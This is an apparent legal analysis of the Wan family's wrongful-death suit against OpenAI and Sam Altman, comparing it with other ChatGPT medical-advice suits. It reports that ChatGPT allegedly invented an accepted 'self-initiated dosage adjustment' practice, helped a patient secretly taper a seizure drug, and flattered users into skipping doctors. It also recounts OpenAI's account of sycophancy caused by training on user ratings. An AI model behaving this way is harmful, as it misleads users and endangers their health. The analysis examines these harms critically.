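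In the antidepressant episode of May 2025, hiding the dose was her own idea, which suggests that she didn't need ChatGPT to teach her to deceive a doctor. But part of the exchange helps her parents. According to Harrison Dupré, ChatGPT told her that she was describing a common practice called "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tolerate and even tacitly permit. Several medical professionals told the New York Times that they had never heard the term.

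Eight months before the lamotrigine plan, ChatGPT had given her a false reason to think that changing a dose in secret was an accepted part of medicine. If she, rather than ChatGPT, raised secrecy again in January, jurors would have to decide how much of that attitude she had learned from ChatGPT. OpenAI could still argue that anyone who has to hide something from her doctor should suspect that it is unsafe.

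Her responsibility may also have changed during the taper. When she asked for the plan in mid-January, she could presumably think clearly, and she may bear a substantial share of the fault for starting it. Within days she reported confusion and gaps in time. California's standard jury instructions compare someone with a physical disability to a reasonably careful person with the same disability. Her parents can argue that a careful person whose seizures were returning would have found it harder to judge whether to continue, and that this is why ChatGPT's reassurances were so harmful.

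They can also argue that a rule against helping patients secretly stop essential drugs exists because some patients will want to do that. If OpenAI should have had such a rule, it seems unfair to let the company escape most of the liability on the ground that Wan was the kind of patient the rule would have protected. California law still allows jurors to reduce the damages, but the argument may persuade them to make a smaller reduction.

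The percentage of the fault that jurors would assign to Wan is hard to predict. The jury in *Fluor* put all the blame on a flight crew that had relied on a defective chart, and jurors in *Cabral* put 90 percent on the driver who died. But those cases involved professional pilots and a man who had veered off a freeway, while Wan was a patient who kept asking whether she was safe. A large reduction in damages seems possible if the log shows that she pushed ChatGPT toward the plan and ignored its warnings, but a small one seems more likely if ChatGPT introduced the secrecy and talked her out of her doubts.

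### The other suits over medical advice

Two earlier suits resemble Wan's more closely than the suicide cases do. Sam Nelson's parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, filed their overdose suit on May 12, 2026. Nelson was a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, who had started using ChatGPT in high school for homework and computer problems, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. He later asked it how to use drugs safely.

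Nelson, like Wan, didn't intend to die, so superseding cause is a poor defense in his case too. Comparative fault could be a bigger problem for his parents than for hers, because he was taking drugs recreationally and many jurors will have less sympathy for that than for a patient worried about her speech. But he was a teenager when he died, and the link between the drugs and an overdose is much easier to prove than that between a taper and SUDEP.

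Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in California on July 22, 2026. He had asked ChatGPT about dizzy spells, one of which had forced him to stop mid-sermon. *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) reports that over time ChatGPT stopped recommending that he see a doctor and told him his symptoms were "not something dangerous". ChatGPT often mixed its advice with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Winters spent weeks resting in a recliner before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, put him in the hospital in July 2025.

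Because Winters survived, he can testify about what he would have done if ChatGPT had kept sending him to a doctor, whereas Wan's parents have to reconstruct her reaction from messages. He also has some medical support, since one of the doctors who treated him allegedly said that his lack of movement had caused the clot, FindLaw reports. OpenAI can reply that he could have called a doctor at any time, but he wasn't hiding anything from one.

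Small relays a description of the Winters suit as the first of its kind, which is true only if advice about an illness is counted separately from advice about drug use. Nelson's parents had sued ten weeks earlier over what they called medical advice. Much of the Wan complaint resembles these two suits. Winters had already accused OpenAI of the "unauthorized practice of medicine", according to MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (2026). Both earlier suits concern GPT-4o and a user who allegedly came to trust it too much. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight state attorneys general also listed dangerous medical advice among the harms when they sued OpenAI two weeks before Wan's parents did.

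Unlike Nelson and Winters, Wan already had a diagnosis, a drug that worked, and a specialist who would have told her to keep taking it. Nelson was asking about drugs that no doctor had recommended, and Winters was trying to find out what was wrong with him. Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT replaced the specialist's treatment with its own plan and then helped her keep that plan from her doctors.

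Wan's own specialist can say what he would have recommended, so her family has a more precise standard for safe advice than the other two families have. OpenAI's best argument about choice is that she had the easiest access of the three users to a doctor who knew her illness, and she decided not to tell him.

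## The decision to sue Sam Altman personally

Bowen Wan's parents have sued Sam Altman as an individual, alongside the OpenAI companies. To win against him, they must connect the advice she received to something he did himself. Nothing published suggests that he knew who she was or knew that she was giving up her seizure drug.

### When a chief executive is liable

A corporation is legally separate from the people who run it, so a chief executive isn't liable for a wrong merely because his company committed it. But in California, an officer who personally directs, authorizes or takes part in a wrong is liable for it, even if he was acting for the company.

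The leading case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). Frances T. owned a condominium in a Los Angeles complex that was having a wave of break-ins. She asked for better outdoor lighting, got none, and installed her own. The association's board ordered her to disconnect it. She obeyed, and that night someone entered her darkened home and raped and robbed her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally as well as the association.

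Under *Frances T.*, a plaintiff must show either that the director authorized, directed or took part in the harmful conduct, or that he knew or should have known of a danger under his control and carelessly failed to deal with it. She must also prove that a reasonably careful person who knew what he knew would have acted differently.

*PMC, Inc. v. Kadisha* (2000) extended this reasoning to people who join a company after the wrongdoing begins. Former employees of PMC had founded a rival company, allegedly with stolen trade secrets, and investors who had no part in the original theft then bought into it and took control. The Court of Appeal let PMC pursue the investors because jurors could find that they had reason to know about the theft and let the company go on using the secrets. But the court added that an officer isn't liable for wrongs he didn't know about, consent to or take part in.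 By analogy, Altman could be liable for keeping a dangerous model on sale even if he had little to do with designing it.

The parents don't need to "pierce the corporate veil" if they can prove that Altman did something wrong himself. Piercing the veil means making owners pay a company's debts. Courts do this when the owners have treated the company as an extension of themselves, for example by mixing its money with theirs, and it would be unjust to let them use the company to avoid liability. A court is unlikely to do so here, because OpenAI has many investors and Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he owned no equity in it.

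### What the lawyers accuse Altman of

KIRO 7 and WPXI report that Wan's parents are suing Altman, but neither says what he allegedly did or which counts name him. In his published remarks, the family's lawyer discusses ChatGPT's design but doesn't explain why he sued Altman.

Lawyers in similar cases have made more specific allegations, which are not the Wan family's. Tech Justice Law's *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) gives a reason for suing each defendant. It alleges that the nonprofit parent betrayed its safety mission, one subsidiary built and sold the product, and another owned the technology. It also alleges that Altman "personally directed the reckless strategy" of putting a rushed release ahead of vulnerable users' safety. Tech Justice Law's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) repeats much of this wording and adds that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies.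 In the suit by Michael Lines, Tech Justice Law alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and cut months of testing to a week.

All three complaints rely mainly on one decision, the timing of GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. Wan's parents have a different law firm, which may have relied on other facts.

*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* groups Altman with the companies as defendants and includes placeholders for ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. California allows such placeholders when plaintiffs don't yet know whom to blame. They could suit the Wan case well, because whoever decided how GPT-4o should handle questions about prescription drugs was probably several levels below Altman. That person would be a more natural defendant than Altman if the parents could identify them.

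Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, makes the broadest accusations. The state alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. That would help Wan's parents more than the launch date would, because their case concerns how the model behaved. But the state makes this allegation in a single sentence, without identifying a feature or a date.

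Florida's lawyers also quote a New Yorker article from April 2026 in which an unnamed board member describes Altman as "unconstrained by truth". A California jury would probably never hear this description, because California's Evidence Code generally bars lawyers from using a person's character to prove what he did on a particular occasion.

### Which claims could succeed against him?

Negligence is the parents' best claim against Altman. An earlier case, *United States Liability Insurance v. Haidinger-Hayes* (1970), had protected a company president whose careless decisions cost another business only money. *Frances T.* kept that protection for financial losses but not for physical injuries, and Wan's parents are suing over a death.

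To hold Altman personally liable, the family must show what he knew about patients who relied on GPT-4o and what he decided. Proving that OpenAI was careless isn't enough. A memo warning him that the model helped users hide things from their doctors would be powerful evidence. If such warnings went no higher than a safety manager, Altman would have a good defense, because the head of a large company has to delegate, and delegating isn't careless in itself.

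The unlicensed-medicine claim is harder to apply to Altman, who didn't diagnose anyone or write a dosing schedule. Section 2052, California's ban on unlicensed practice, also covers people who aid or abet it, so the parents could argue that he aided it by offering ChatGPT to patients. But aiding a wrong normally requires knowing about it, and Altman could answer that he believed ChatGPT was giving out information, which is lawful.

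Strict product liability may be the weakest of the main claims against Altman. It applies to businesses in the chain of distribution, such as manufacturers, wholesalers and shops. An executive works for one of those businesses but usually isn't part of the chain himself.

The parents could try *Bay Summit Community Association v. Shell Oil* (1996), a case about leaking plastic plumbing. Shell had supplied the resin and promoted the pipes. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant outside the usual chain can be strictly liable if three things are true:

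- it benefited financially and directly from sales of the product
- it played a necessary part in bringing the product to market
- it had control or substantial influence over how the product was made or distributed

Altman seems to meet the last two conditions. The first is doubtful if he still has no equity, although Florida alleges that he benefited "personally and directly". A judge might also hesitate to apply strict liability to executives at all, because it requires no fault and would make them pay even for defects they had tried to prevent. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that an officer is liable only for his own wrongs. It also wouldn't serve one of the doctrine's main purposes, since an individual can't spread the cost of injuries across millions of customers as a company can.

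The negligence version of the failure-to-warn claim would depend on what Altman knew and what he told the public. On OpenAI's podcast in June 2025, he said that people put a lot of trust in ChatGPT even though it hallucinates, or makes things up. This is good evidence that he knew about misplaced trust seven months before Wan's taper. He can reply that the remark was itself a warning.

Two months later, Altman presented GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", a line that Florida's lawyers quote. He also interviewed a cancer patient on stage about using ChatGPT to understand her diagnosis. Someone who heard both messages might well remember the second. But he was promoting a newer model than the one Wan used, and her parents would need evidence that she had seen the launch.

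If the parents have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law, they would gain almost nothing by including Altman in that claim. In *Emery v. Visa International* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that liability requires personal participation in the unlawful practice and "unbridled control" over it. Wan's subscription fees went to OpenAI, and a court order against a company also binds the officers who know about it.

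The wrongful-death and survival claims against Altman would fail if none of these did.

### A launch in 2024 and a death in 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-4o 21 months before Wan died. The law sets no maximum gap between a careless decision and the injury, and carmakers are regularly liable for designs they approved years before a crash. The bigger problem for the claim against Altman is that OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o after launch, so the model Wan consulted in January 2026 was different from the one Altman allegedly rushed out. Lines's lawyers blame some of those later updates for the way the model mirrored users' moods.

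The parents would also have to show that the missing tests would have revealed the danger to her. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the tests OpenAI compressed into a week concerned catastrophic risks, such as whether GPT-4o could help someone build a biological weapon. More time for those tests would probably have revealed nothing about seizure drugs. An allegation that the rush left no time to study long conversations of any kind would be more relevant, but the parents would need evidence that OpenAI had planned such a study.

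Several later decisions came much closer in time to Wan's death, and Altman publicly took part in some of them. In April 2025 he wrote on X that updates had made GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". In August, after users protested OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5, he announced that subscribers could have the old model back. In October he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT fairly restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and would now relax many of those restrictions.

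Altman's August decision to bring back GPT-4o looks like the parents' best evidence against him. Without it, Wan couldn't have been using GPT-4o in ChatGPT the following January, and the parents don't need a leaked email to show that Altman was involved. By that August, OpenAI had published its own health test, in which GPT-4o scored far below a newer model, o3. If Altman knew that result then, jurors could ask why he didn't at least direct medical questions to a better model.

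Altman could reasonably answer that users badly wanted GPT-4o, that a low score doesn't mean a model will endanger patients, and that GPT-5 might have written Wan the same schedule. The parents could test the last point by giving her messages to GPT-5. No published account indicates whether their complaint mentions the August decision. If it relies only on the launch, they would benefit from amending it.

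### How courts have treated other executives

The closest precedents concern Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. Families in the federal social media litigation sued him along with his company, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled for him twice in 2024. In April she rejected the argument that being Meta's public face and knowing so much about its products gave him a personal duty to disclose Instagram's dangers. In November she dismissed the remaining theory, that he was liable as an officer, because control over a company's activities was not enough and the families hadn't described his participation specifically enough. The litigation against Meta continued.

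Altman will surely cite those rulings. The allegations in the other ChatGPT cases are more specific than those rejected in the rulings, because they identify a decision, a date and people he allegedly overruled. Claims against him would be vulnerable to dismissal if a complaint described him only as OpenAI's leader and public face.

Gonzalez Rogers has also dismissed claims against Altman in a dispute over OpenAI's name. Courthouse News' *Trademark infringement case against OpenAI can proceed* (2025) reports that she removed him and his co-founder Greg Brockman from the counterclaims but kept a trademark claim against the company. The counterclaims came from Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur whom OpenAI had sued first, according to Daily Journal's *Court allows company claims to proceed in OpenAI v Ravine*. A trademark ruling is a weak guide to a wrongful-death case, but it shows that a court can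 dismiss claims against executives while letting a claim against their company proceed.

Courts don't always dismiss claims against executives early in a case. In the litigation over Juul's e-cigarettes, another federal judge in California, William Orrick, let claims proceed against the company's founders and several directors. They had allegedly taken part in the marketing that attracted teenagers, which is the sort of direct involvement that *Frances T.* requires.

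*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over a teenage boy's suicide, named the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants. Both are engineers who helped create the technology, so they were closer to the product than Altman is to GPT-4o. In their motions, they argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and Judge Anne Conway let the boy's mother gather evidence about their connections with the state. Altman can't make the same argument in San Francisco because he lives in California. The founders joined the settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were responsible for the boy's death.

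None of the reported rulings in the ChatGPT injury cases decides whether Altman is personally liable. In the coordinated proceeding, motions attacking the complaints had to wait for a coordination trial judge. In the federal suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, Judge Richard Seeborg decided only that the suit could go ahead alongside the mother's state case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won’t be halted* (2026) explains that the two cases plead the same kinds of claims but concern different deaths. Now that the federal suit can proceed, that court could be the first to decide whether Altman is a proper defendant in a ChatGPT death case.

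#### The Florida and Texas suits

Florida may find it easier than the Wan family to hold Altman liable. Its attorney general is suing under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and also alleges a public nuisance. In *State v. Beach Blvd Automotive Finance* (2014), a Florida appeals court held that the attorney general can hold an individual liable for a company's deceptive practices if he either took part in them or had some control over them, and knew or should have known about them. A chief executive nearly always has some control, but California's rule requires Wan's parents to show more than that.

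Suing Altman personally is harder in Florida because he lives outside the state. Like the founders in *Garcia*, he can argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him. The attorney general tries to preempt this argument by alleging that Altman created, directed or approved conduct that reached Floridians.

Texas's attorney general has sued Altman too. Neither state's suit can compensate Wan's parents, but sworn testimony from Altman in either suit could help the parents' lawyers.

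### Does naming Altman keep the case in state court?

Plaintiffs' lawyers often prefer state courts and are sometimes said to name a local executive to stay there. A defendant can usually move a case to federal court if the two sides are citizens of different states or countries. It can't do so on that basis if any defendant properly sued and served is a citizen of the state where the plaintiffs filed. Altman is a Californian, so having him as a defendant would block such a move from a California court.

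Even without Altman as a defendant, a single OpenAI company with California citizenship would be enough to keep the case out of federal court on diversity grounds. A corporation is a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. In its answer to a suit by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, OpenAI (2025) gave San Francisco as its principal place of business, and Florida's lawyers located all five OpenAI companies they sued in the same city.

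Some defendants try to avoid this rule by moving a case within hours of its filing, before anyone has served them with the papers. Naming Altman wouldn't prevent that, since he wouldn't have been served yet either.

The Soelberg estate's suit also contradicts the theory. According to *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*, a page by the estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, Altman is a defendant in that suit too, but the firm chose to file it in federal court.

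### Evidence, pressure and publicity

Access to evidence is a better reason for suing Altman, because making him a defendant could make it easier to question him early. California lets a plaintiff summon an opposing company's officers by notice, so the parents could question him even if they sued only OpenAI. But in *Liberty Mutual Insurance v. Superior Court* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that plaintiffs ordinarily can't start by questioning a company's president unless he has unique or superior knowledge of the facts. They have to try lower-ranking employees and written questions first. A chief executive accused of his own wrongdoing would have difficulty claiming that someone else knows more about it.

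As a defendant, Altman would also have to answer written questions and requests to admit facts, which plaintiffs can send only to parties. His personal records could become relevant, as Brockman's diary did in Musk's suit, which named both men. At the 2026 trial, Brockman had to read diary entries to the jury, and Florida's attorney general now quotes the diary in the case against Altman.

A plaintiff can sometimes get an executive's testimony without suing the executive personally. Mark Zuckerberg testified in the Los Angeles trial over social media addiction in February 2026, although the only remaining defendants were companies.

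Suing Altman could also increase the pressure on OpenAI to settle, since he would have to give up time for the case and risk a verdict against him personally. His money is less likely to be at stake, because California's Labor Code generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs, and companies routinely promise their officers similar protection. Adding him would not increase the compensation the parents could collect, because OpenAI already has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Proof that Altman approved a dangerous decision might support punitive damages against OpenAI, but the parents could offer that proof without suing him.

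Altman's name attracts attention. WPXI put it in the headline of its report on the Wan suit, whereas Law360, which writes for lawyers, mentioned only OpenAI in its summary. Neither the parents nor their lawyer has said in the published reports whether the lawyer wanted publicity or the parents wanted a person, and not just a company, to answer for their daughter's death. Florida's attorney general has been explicit about wanting to hold Altman personally liable.

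Suing Altman personally also has disadvantages. He can file his own demurrer, and if it succeeded, OpenAI could announce an early victory in a case it might still lose. Relying on his public statements could also lead to a motion under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants seek quick dismissal of claims based on what they said about public issues. Unlike a demurrer, that motion normally halts the exchange of evidence, and a defendant who wins it can make the plaintiffs pay his legal fees. The law has an exception for some statements that sellers make about their own products, but the parents' lawyers would want to be sure it covered Altman's posts about GPT-4o before basing a claim on them.

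## The argument that racing competitors led OpenAI to ship a product it could not control

Bowen Wan's lawyers also argue that racing its competitors led OpenAI to sell a chatbot it couldn't control, one that could give her such advice. This is largely a claim about motive, and it matters most to whether a jury could award punitive damages as well as compensation.

Accounts of the case differ on OpenAI's motive. EconoTimes reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of putting engagement and user growth ahead of safeguards, which a company without rivals might also do. In the remark WPXI quotes, Benjamin Schenk talks about ChatGPT's warm manner and doesn't mention a race. The most detailed allegations about a race come from the Raine family's suit and others like it. Different law firms brought those suits, and Wan's parents can't treat the allegations in them as proof.

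The argument needs five things to be true:

1. OpenAI had rivals it was anxious to beat.
2. It cut safety work on GPT-4o to launch sooner.
3. It knew it couldn't reliably control the model.
4. It released the model anyway.
5. Wan died as a result.

The rivalry is easy to prove, but the link to Wan's death is much harder.

### A launch one day before Google's

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Google had announced two months earlier that its annual developer conference would open on May 14. The Raines allege that Altman moved the launch forward after learning that Google would show a new version of Gemini, its competing model, and that this left one week for safety tests planned to take months. The dates fit that account, but they also fit an ordinary business decision to time the launch of a finished product to draw attention away from Google.

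The Washington Post's July 2024 investigation supports part of the allegation. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the safety team began its final tests. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." A company spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't cut corners, though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them but that it wasn't the best way to work.

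That week covered only part of the testing. In its *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), OpenAI wrote that from early March until late June, more than 100 outside testers tried to provoke bad behavior from versions of the model. The testing therefore began about two months before the launch, but OpenAI released the model more than a month before the outside testers finished.

OpenAI could also point to its delay of the new voice mode it demonstrated at the launch. In June 2024 it postponed the release, partly to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content. A company that cared only about beating Google would probably have released it. But the delay also shows that OpenAI was able to wait when it thought a feature wasn't ready.

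Some evidence of competitive pressure comes from OpenAI and its staff. In its 2018 charter, the company worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Jan Leike, who led a team working on the safety of future AI systems, resigned the week GPT-4o launched and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

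All three statements help show that people at OpenAI understood how competition can affect safety, but none is about medical advice. The charter and the 2025 policy concern much more dangerous systems, and Leike didn't name GPT-4o in his criticism.

### What OpenAI learned about the model

In the system card's section on health, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 89 percent of a set of medical licensing questions correctly, up from 78 percent for its predecessor. It added that such tests measured clinical knowledge, not how useful the model would be in real medical work. OpenAI also reported that some early testers had used language suggesting an emotional bond with the model, and said the subject needed more study.

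These passages show that OpenAI knew in 2024 that it hadn't measured something important, but not that it knew GPT-4o would talk patients out of seeing doctors.

The company learned much more from an update to GPT-4o that it released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) explains what went wrong. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In one stage of training, software scores a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's replies. People often like agreement, and OpenAI thought the new score had weakened the one keeping flattery in check.

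OpenAI's standard tests didn't reveal the problem, and users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test in its launch process that specifically measured sycophancy. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried this version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

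OpenAI's own account is better evidence for Wan's parents than the launch party, because it describes a release that went ahead despite a warning and had a fault close to the one they allege. The BBC reported at the time that one user said ChatGPT had praised their decision to stop taking their medication. That single post was unverified, but it described almost the same danger nearly nine months before Wan began her taper.

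The episode is weaker evidence of a race. OpenAI said it went ahead because users liked the update, and it didn't mention a rival's launch date. OpenAI also reversed the decision within days, which looks more like correcting a mistake than indifference to safety. But Altman had complained about the last couple of updates, so withdrawing only the latest one may have left some of the problem in place.

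### A model that kept changing

In its May 2025 explanation, OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the first year alone. These are some of the main changes to GPT-4o and to how ChatGPT used it:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| November 2024 | An update aims for more natural and engaging writing |
| January 2025 | An update adds more recent knowledge and more emoji |
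| March 2025 | An update aims for a more intuitive and collaborative model |
| April 10, 2025 | ChatGPT starts drawing on subscribers' past conversations |
| April 25–28, 2025 | OpenAI releases the sycophantic update and starts to withdraw it |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which soon returns for subscribers |
| September 2025 | OpenAI starts moving some sensitive conversations to other models |

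This history is the biggest problem with the argument. If GPT-4o's agreeableness came from an update in 2025, longer testing in May 2024 couldn't have found it. Longer testing also couldn't have shown how the model would behave when drawing on months of past conversations, because ChatGPT didn't yet do that.

If OpenAI had waited until the fall of 2024 and completed every planned test, it would still have had more than a year to make the same updates before Wan asked for a schedule. The delay would have helped her only if the extra tests had led OpenAI to train the model differently, and if that improvement had lasted through the later updates.

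The Nelson suit offers some evidence that the launch itself mattered. Dataconomy's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT advice allegedly led to son’s overdose* (2026) reports the allegation that ChatGPT at first refused to advise Sam Nelson on drug use but gave him specific guidance after GPT-4o arrived. If the logs confirm this, the new model was less cautious than the old one about at least one dangerous medical subject. But comparing one user's conversations before and after the launch provides only weak evidence, because Nelson may have learned to phrase his questions differently. His family, too, describes a motive other than racing competitors. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to increase engagement.

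If OpenAI has kept the May 2024 version, Wan's lawyers could run her messages through both it and the version she used. Similar replies would suggest that the problem was there at launch. If replies telling her to keep going came only from the later version, the rush to beat Google would have little to do with her death.

#### Keeping GPT-4o on sale

The parents' argument would be stronger if it relied on OpenAI's decision to keep offering GPT-4o instead of on the launch. By January 2026, OpenAI knew far more about the model than it had in May 2024. In October 2025, it published a test in which clinicians compared GPT-4o with an updated GPT-5. In conversations that suggested emotional reliance on ChatGPT, GPT-5 gave 42 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers. OpenAI kept selling access to GPT-4o for more than three months after publishing those results.

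The New York Times reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He called it a "Code Orange", and the company set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. In early December, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT. News organizations reported that he postponed other projects, including AI agents for health.

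This evidence is much closer in time to Wan's taper than the launch is. OpenAI's competitors wanted its subscribers, some of whom had protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. One could reasonably infer that OpenAI kept the model partly to avoid losing them.

The parents can only infer that OpenAI kept GPT-4o to avoid losing customers. The reported memos concerned ChatGPT as a whole, and OpenAI was putting most of its effort into newer models. Very few users still chose GPT-4o, so keeping it would have done little to help OpenAI meet a target for daily users. The parents need an internal document showing that someone weighed the risks of keeping GPT-4o against the risk of losing customers. Without one, OpenAI can say that it was respecting the wishes of adults who liked the model.

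### What a motive proves in court

The parents don't have to prove a motive for their strict product liability claims. If a defect in GPT-4o caused the death, OpenAI is liable whether or not it was racing Google. The judge could even keep some of the evidence about the race from the jury, because section 352 of California's Evidence Code allows a judge to exclude evidence whose value as proof is substantially outweighed by the risk of prejudice or wasted time. For example, evidence that a party was planned before the safety tests might anger jurors without helping them much with questions about a seizure drug.

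Motive is more useful on the negligence claim, though it isn't an element there either. Jurors must decide whether a reasonably careful company would have taken a precaution, such as delaying the release for more tests. OpenAI would have lost publicity and perhaps customers by waiting a few months, but jurors could reasonably consider that a minor loss if the tests would have uncovered a deadly fault. Evidence of a race also makes carelessness easier to believe, since it explains why capable engineers might have skipped a step they knew was important.

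The parents have to identify the work that OpenAI skipped and show that it would have mattered, because competition isn't wrongful in itself. Nearly every company works to a deadline and watches its rivals, and some users benefit from getting a better product sooner.

### Punitive damages

The racing argument matters most to the demand for punitive damages, which the parents would ordinarily have to seek through the survival claim. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows these damages when a defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Wan's parents would most naturally allege malice. The statute's definition of malice includes "despicable conduct" carried on with "a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others", so they don't need to show that OpenAI wanted to hurt anyone.

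In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a drunk-driving case, the California Supreme Court said that conscious disregard requires a defendant to have known the probable dangerous consequences of his conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. Carelessness does not meet this standard, even if it causes severe harm.

To win punitive damages, the parents would also need clear and convincing evidence of malice, meaning that malice must be highly probable. For compensation, they only have to show that their account is more likely than not. The same jury could therefore find OpenAI negligent and still decline to award punitive damages.

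The type of knowledge matters because a company can't consciously disregard a danger that it merely should have noticed. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the suit by Zane Shamblin's parents, notes that they allege both actual and constructive knowledge of the risks. Constructive knowledge means that OpenAI should have known, which can support a negligence claim. Bloomberg Law reports a more useful allegation from the Nelson suit, that giving tailored medical advice went against OpenAI's own safety metrics. If OpenAI had measured how often GPT-4o gave such advice and seen bad results, Wan's parents could use those results too.

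#### The Pinto and the talcum powder

The closest California precedent for the race argument is probably *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). A Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver, Lily Gray, and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The Court of Appeal described the Pinto as a rush project in which styling came before engineering. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut that to $3.5 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award.

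Ford's rush was only background. Its own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was dangerous, and its managers knew they could make the car much safer for a few dollars but decided to wait. Wan's parents have evidence of a hurried launch but, so far, no equivalent of the crash tests. The April 2025 episode comes closest, and OpenAI responded by withdrawing the update.

OpenAI would prefer to rely on *Johnson & Johnson Talcum Powder Cases* (2019). Eva Echeverria had blamed her ovarian cancer on talcum powder, and a jury awarded her $417 million, mostly in punitive damages. The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the punitive damages couldn't stand. Scientists disagreed about whether talc caused the disease, and the company's criticisms of the studies weren't unreasonable. OpenAI could say that in January 2026 experts were still learning how chatbots affect patients, and that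 GPT-4o also gave many people good advice. The argument would be less convincing about the alleged advice to hide the taper, because scientists don't debate whether patients should keep such a change from their doctors.

#### Whose decision was it?

Under section 3294, a company owes punitive damages for a malicious act only if an officer, director or managing agent committed it, authorized it, approved it afterwards, or knowingly employed an unfit person in disregard of others' safety.

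Altman is an officer, so his decisions would count whether or not he is personally liable to the family. Managing agents can include people well below the top executives. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), a manager who supervised eight convenience stores had fired an employee for testifying at a hearing. The California Supreme Court held that the manager was a managing agent because she had substantial discretion over decisions that determined company policy. By that test, the head of ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify, and so might a less senior manager who set the policy on medical questions.

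The parents may find it easier to prove that executives approved the conduct afterward. If the executives learned that GPT-4o was helping patients avoid their doctors and kept selling it unchanged, it wouldn't matter much who had made the original mistake.

#### How large could the punishment be?

Punitive awards can be far smaller than a company's size suggests. In *Simon v. San Paolo U.S. Holding Co.* (2005), a man won $5,000 for fraud in a failed property sale, plus $1.7 million in punitive damages. The California Supreme Court cut the punitive damages to $50,000, ten times his loss, to keep them in proportion to the harm.

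If a judge applied the same ratio only to Wan's own losses, two monthly ChatGPT subscriptions at $20 each would support about $400 in punitive damages. But *Simon* allows judges in some cases to consider harm that the compensation doesn't cover. The parents can argue that the harm here was a death, and that the gap in California's survival rules shouldn't make the penalty for killing someone smaller than the penalty for injuring her. This argument seems right, but OpenAI would fight it because so much money depends on it.

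Other families face similar rules. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate is also seeking punitive damages from OpenAI, according to Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts* (2026). Evidence about the 2024 launch will probably come out in several of these cases, which would save Wan's parents some of the cost of finding it.

### What "could not control" means

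"A product it could not control" can describe two different failures. One is that OpenAI couldn't predict or guarantee each of GPT-4o's replies. This is true of every large language model, because its behavior comes from training on text and examples, and nobody writes the individual answers. OpenAI has more or less admitted this by saying that its models don't fully follow its published rules and warning that safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

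The argument could also mean that OpenAI had no way to stop GPT-4o from planning a patient's withdrawal from an essential drug, but this is much more doubtful. OpenAI could retrain the model, check its replies with separate software, or transfer a conversation to another model. Even if those measures failed, it could stop offering GPT-4o, as it did for most users in August 2025 and for everyone in ChatGPT the following February.

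International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (2026) reports that prosecutors in a group of state lawsuits from October 2026 accuse OpenAI of failing to adequately control advanced AI capable of deception and unauthorized cyberattacks. Those allegations concern other systems that take actions. Wan's parents object to the answers GPT-4o gave to her questions, so a jury would learn very little about her case from evidence about hacking.

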